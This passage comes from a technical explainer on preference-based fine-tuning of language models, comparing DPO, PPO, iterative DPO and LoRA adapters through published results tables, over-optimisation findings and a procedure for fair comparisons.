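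The same division can also silently cancel a reward that a developer has added. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. They added a bonus of 1 to correct verdicts if the judge was usually right whichever of the two stories came first. Within each group, the bonus either doubled the reward for every correct verdict or changed none of them. Rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the bonus had essentially no effect.

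### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights. It adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the thin matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. After training, the developer adds the product to the original matrix once, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

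Sidahmed and colleagues used adapters for the reward model, the policy and the value model. In the text tasks, they trained less than 0.1% of the large model's parameters. These are their results for policies built on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. For some tasks, a larger PaLM 2 model judged whether responses were harmless or actions were correct. For the others, it compared responses with a baseline's.

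| Task | Full training | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Helpful responses | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Summaries of message threads | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Operating an Android device | 81.6% | 86.4% |

The adapter column reports the best result from four ranks, an advantage that full training lacked. This makes little difference here, since using rank 16 throughout changes only the first row, to 96.4%. Model size matters more. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, the adapter policy won only 31.7% of the Reddit comparisons and the fully trained policy won 48.4%, a gap that the paper describes as marginal.

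Adapters also saved less than the rule of thumb suggests. Reinforcement learning with adapters needed 74% to 80% of the usual peak memory and ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The rule leaves out the intermediate results that a network stores during training, and adapters don't speed up text generation. Reward model training, which involves no generation, ran up to 1.9 times as fast.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

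Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it has no reward model to exploit.

They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 comparisons. They used seven values of β, to allow different amounts of KL divergence, and three losses:

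- DPO's loss, which always rewards a wider gap z
- SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − z), which stops pushing once the gap reaches 1
- IPO's loss, (z − 1)², which pushes the gap back down if it exceeds 1.

GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, and the policy's win rate served as the gold reward. This sample size gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one run.

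As KL divergence increased, quality first rose and then fell for all three losses. Runs with a loose KL limit often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even one pass through the data can be too much. IPO over-optimised least, as its loss would suggest.

The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences and started to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models were more resistant. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the reward model had a large effect on where quality peaked, while the size of the policy had almost no effect. The two results are compatible, because a larger DPO policy is also a larger reward model.

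Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, R = d(a − b ln d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support win rates rising and then falling as d increases, but don't show which of the two formulas describes DPO.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had much relation to the win rate, and nothing DPO calculates during training gave advance sign of the fall. Penalising length didn't solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

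Raychev and colleagues later saw a similar decline with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs and a judge labels them, so fresh samples don't prevent over-optimisation when the judge can be wrong. Policies trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. These figures overstate the real decline, because the highest of about 47 noisy ratings will usually be too high by chance. Still, one policy's rating fell from 803 to 501, which seems too far for luck alone.

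### Where the probability goes

In policy 2's case, the loss left 92% of the probability unaccounted for, and two papers study where it goes. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove under idealised conditions that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, and so do some policies that PPO cannot reach. They then trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response appeared in none of the comparisons. The reward model also overrated unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

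Rafailov and colleagues make a similar argument using contradictory labels. If one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the loss is lowest whenever A and B stay equally likely. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them or by giving nearly all of it to a third response. Real datasets contain many contradictions and cover a tiny share of possible responses, so many policies minimize the loss, and the training data don't determine which one a run will find.

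DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one. This isn't always harmful. In the summarisation runs, win rates first improved as preferred responses became less probable, and fell only after their probability had dropped further. The policy may be moving towards summaries better than both of those in the pair, or towards worse ones, and the only way to find out is to have a judge read its output.

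Raheja and Pochhi describe one proposed fix, a hybrid method called HyPO. It uses DPO's loss on the existing comparisons and adds back PPO's KL penalty, measured on fresh responses from the policy. Unlike DPO, HyPO has to generate responses during training, but it still doesn't need a reward model.

### DPO's early wins over PPO

The original DPO paper reported that DPO outperformed PPO on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Since that version used the true reward, its worse result must have come from PPO's optimisation rather than from errors in a reward model. Comparing the methods at equal KL also puts PPO at a disadvantage, as explained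 earlier.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate against human summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

The DPO paper has no useful PPO result for dialogue. It tested a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which that model beat the base model. It used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

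### Tuned PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had been losing because of poor settings. They made three changes to a standard version:

- normalising the advantages
- using much larger batches
- letting the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the policy.

The effect was largest in programming. The researchers trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of coding problems with tests, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed.

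| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO, standard version | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| PPO with all three changes | 44.4% | 9.1% |

DPO was clearly better than the standard version of PPO but clearly worse than PPO with all three changes. The paper's main text reports no comparable series of changes to DPO on these problems, so some of the final gap may also come from unequal tuning, this time in PPO's favour.

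On CodeContests, a harder set, the SFT model solved 15.2% of test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none and produced meaningless fragments of code. But PPO's advantage depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, PPO solved slightly fewer introductory problems than SFT alone (29.4% against 30.0%).

In dialogue the gap was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's comparisons, and GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

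*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on a wide range of datasets and tests, and varied the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. A later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), cites that paper and Xu and colleagues for the conclusion that PPO can outperform DPO when its settings are right.

PPO does not always outperform DPO. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues described earlier, PPO performed only about as well as DPO with a good reward model, and worse with a badly matched one. PPO has more parts to get wrong, so a team with little time for tuning may well get a better policy from DPO.

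### The loss or the fresh samples

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their training data. PPO trains on responses that the current policy has just generated, while DPO normally trains on a fixed set that another model may have generated. Iterative DPO helps separate the effects of these two differences because it keeps DPO's loss but uses new responses. In each round, the policy generates new pairs, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on them.

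Xu and colleagues tested all three on Anthropic's dialogue data. A separate reward model that played no part in training scored the results.

| Training | Source of the responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.532 |
| DPO | Fixed dataset | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | The policy, in rounds | 0.678 |
| PPO | The policy, continually | 0.718 |

Switching to the policy's own responses closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap between DPO and PPO, or about 63%. This is only a rough estimate of what fresh samples contribute, because the switch also replaced human labels with a reward model's, and PPO's samples were fresher than iterative DPO's.

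The split looks quite different on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. With Llama 2, iterative DPO raised the share of safe responses from 95.8% to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. But its helpfulness score of −2.96 was close to DPO's −2.86 and far below PPO's 1.69. In the APPS experiment, iterative DPO did worse than SFT even though the tests gave it nearly perfect labels. Fresh samples seem to explain much of PPO's advantage in some tasks and little of it in others.

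According to a theoretical result by Song and colleagues, summarised by Raheja and Pochhi, offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the comparisons cover the responses of every policy that training might produce. Online methods need coverage only of the best policy's responses, because they can discover and correct other responses during training.

A developer can narrow the gap without new samples by first fine-tuning the starting model on responses like those in the comparisons. The original DPO paper recommends this step when another model wrote the compared responses. On SafeRLHF, the step raised the share of safe responses after DPO from 55.4% to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the share further, to 80.8%.

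Iterative DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency because it requires generating new responses during training, as well as either a reward model or a continual supply of human labels.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Give every method the same starting model and the same comparisons.** *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tested DPO and an alternative objective that it calls "direct reward" on Anthropic's comparisons. It measured win rates against the original instruction-tuned Qwen model. Starting from that model, DPO won 46.9% and direct reward 72.4%. Starting from a version with extra supervised fine-tuning, DPO won 82.0% and direct reward 73.8%. The choice of starting model reversed the order. With Gemma, direct reward won from both starting points.

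2. **Match the tuning effort.** Fix the number of runs or the amount of computation that each method may use to find its settings, and report every setting tried. In Raychev and colleagues' online DPO, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 360 to 1122. A comparison that used only the first value would have badly underrated the method. The best β was the smallest one they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better.

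3. **Use a judge that had no part in training.** If PPO's own reward model chooses the winner, PPO has an unfair advantage. The wording of the judge's instructions matters as well. When GPT-4 simply had to say which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When the instructions also asked for concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the 58% from people. The judge should therefore agree with people on a sample of the actual outputs before anyone relies on it.

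4. **Control for length, and decide in advance how to count ties.** A developer can compare win rates among responses of similar length, or estimate how much the judge favours long answers and subtract it. Ties can change the apparent size of a win. In the Gemma experiment, direct reward from the instruction-tuned model won 236 comparisons, lost 109 and tied 455. Without ties, that is a win rate of 68.4%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 57.9%.

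5. **Measure the whole curve.** Save checkpoints throughout every run, repeat the runs with several strengths of KL limit, and plot quality against KL divergence. Then compare the peaks, since KL is a poor yardstick between methods. Use one set of prompts to find each peak and another to measure its height, because otherwise the method with more checkpoints gets more chances to be lucky. Each method should also use its own best sampling temperature, as PPO's summaries in the DPO paper got much worse at high temperatures and DPO's did not.

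6. **Count all the costs.** These include human labels, responses generated, peak memory and the computation spent on failed runs. DPO's bill should include the cost of producing its comparisons, and PPO's should include training the reward model. PPO can also use prompts that have no labels. Withholding them makes the data equal but removes one of PPO's real advantages, so it is worth running the comparison both ways.

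A developer can also compare the methods at the same total budget. The money that DPO saves on computation might then pay for more preference comparisons. This test helps the developer decide which method to buy, while a test with equal data shows which method learns more from the same labels.

### A win at one checkpoint

Suppose a team compares DPO with PPO from the same starting model, and both follow Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula. The invented coefficients are a = 0.9 and b = 0.45 for DPO, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for PPO. With these values, DPO improves faster at first but starts to decline sooner.

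| d | KL (nats) | DPO's gold reward | PPO's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | **1.22** | 1.09 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 | **1.48** |

The best PPO policy scores 1.48 and the best DPO policy 1.22, so PPO's real advantage is 0.26. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence looks fair but is misleading. At 4 nats, DPO scores 0.26 higher. At 55 nats, PPO scores 1.48 higher, but nobody would use a DPO policy that had lost its entire gain. A developer limited to a short run should still choose DPO.

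Raychev and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind in a real experiment. They trained one policy against a reasoning judge that they had fine-tuned, and another against the same judge without fine-tuning. At step 460, the last shared checkpoint, the policy trained without the fine-tuned judge led 542 to 501. But the policy trained with it had peaked at 803, higher than the other policy ever reached. Comparing only the final models would have suggested that fine-tuning the judge didn't help.

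### Rewards checked by a program, and current practice

For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned reward model with a program that scores outputs. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, PPO used a reward of 10 if the policy's code passed every test and 0 otherwise. This needs no preference comparisons, and the score doesn't depend on a neural network's estimate of quality. However, the reward reflects only what the tests check, so code that passes them but fails on other inputs still gets the full reward. The method also doesn't work for tasks where a program can't measure quality, such as explaining the moon landing in a way a six-year-old would enjoy.

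Recent pipelines combine learned rewards with rewards that a program can verify. Reinforcement learning for the Nemotron-Cascade reasoning models, described in 2025, began with an RLHF stage that used a learned reward model. Separate stages with verifiable rewards followed for areas such as maths and coding. The learned reward model scores tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, and a program scores those with a definite answer.

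*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically use DPO on models that have already had alignment training, with clean, high-quality comparisons, and that its sensitivity to noisy labels is the main obstacle to replacing PPO on large, messy datasets. This fits Xu and colleagues' results on SafeRLHF, where DPO improved a great deal after they adapted the starting model and filtered the comparison pairs.
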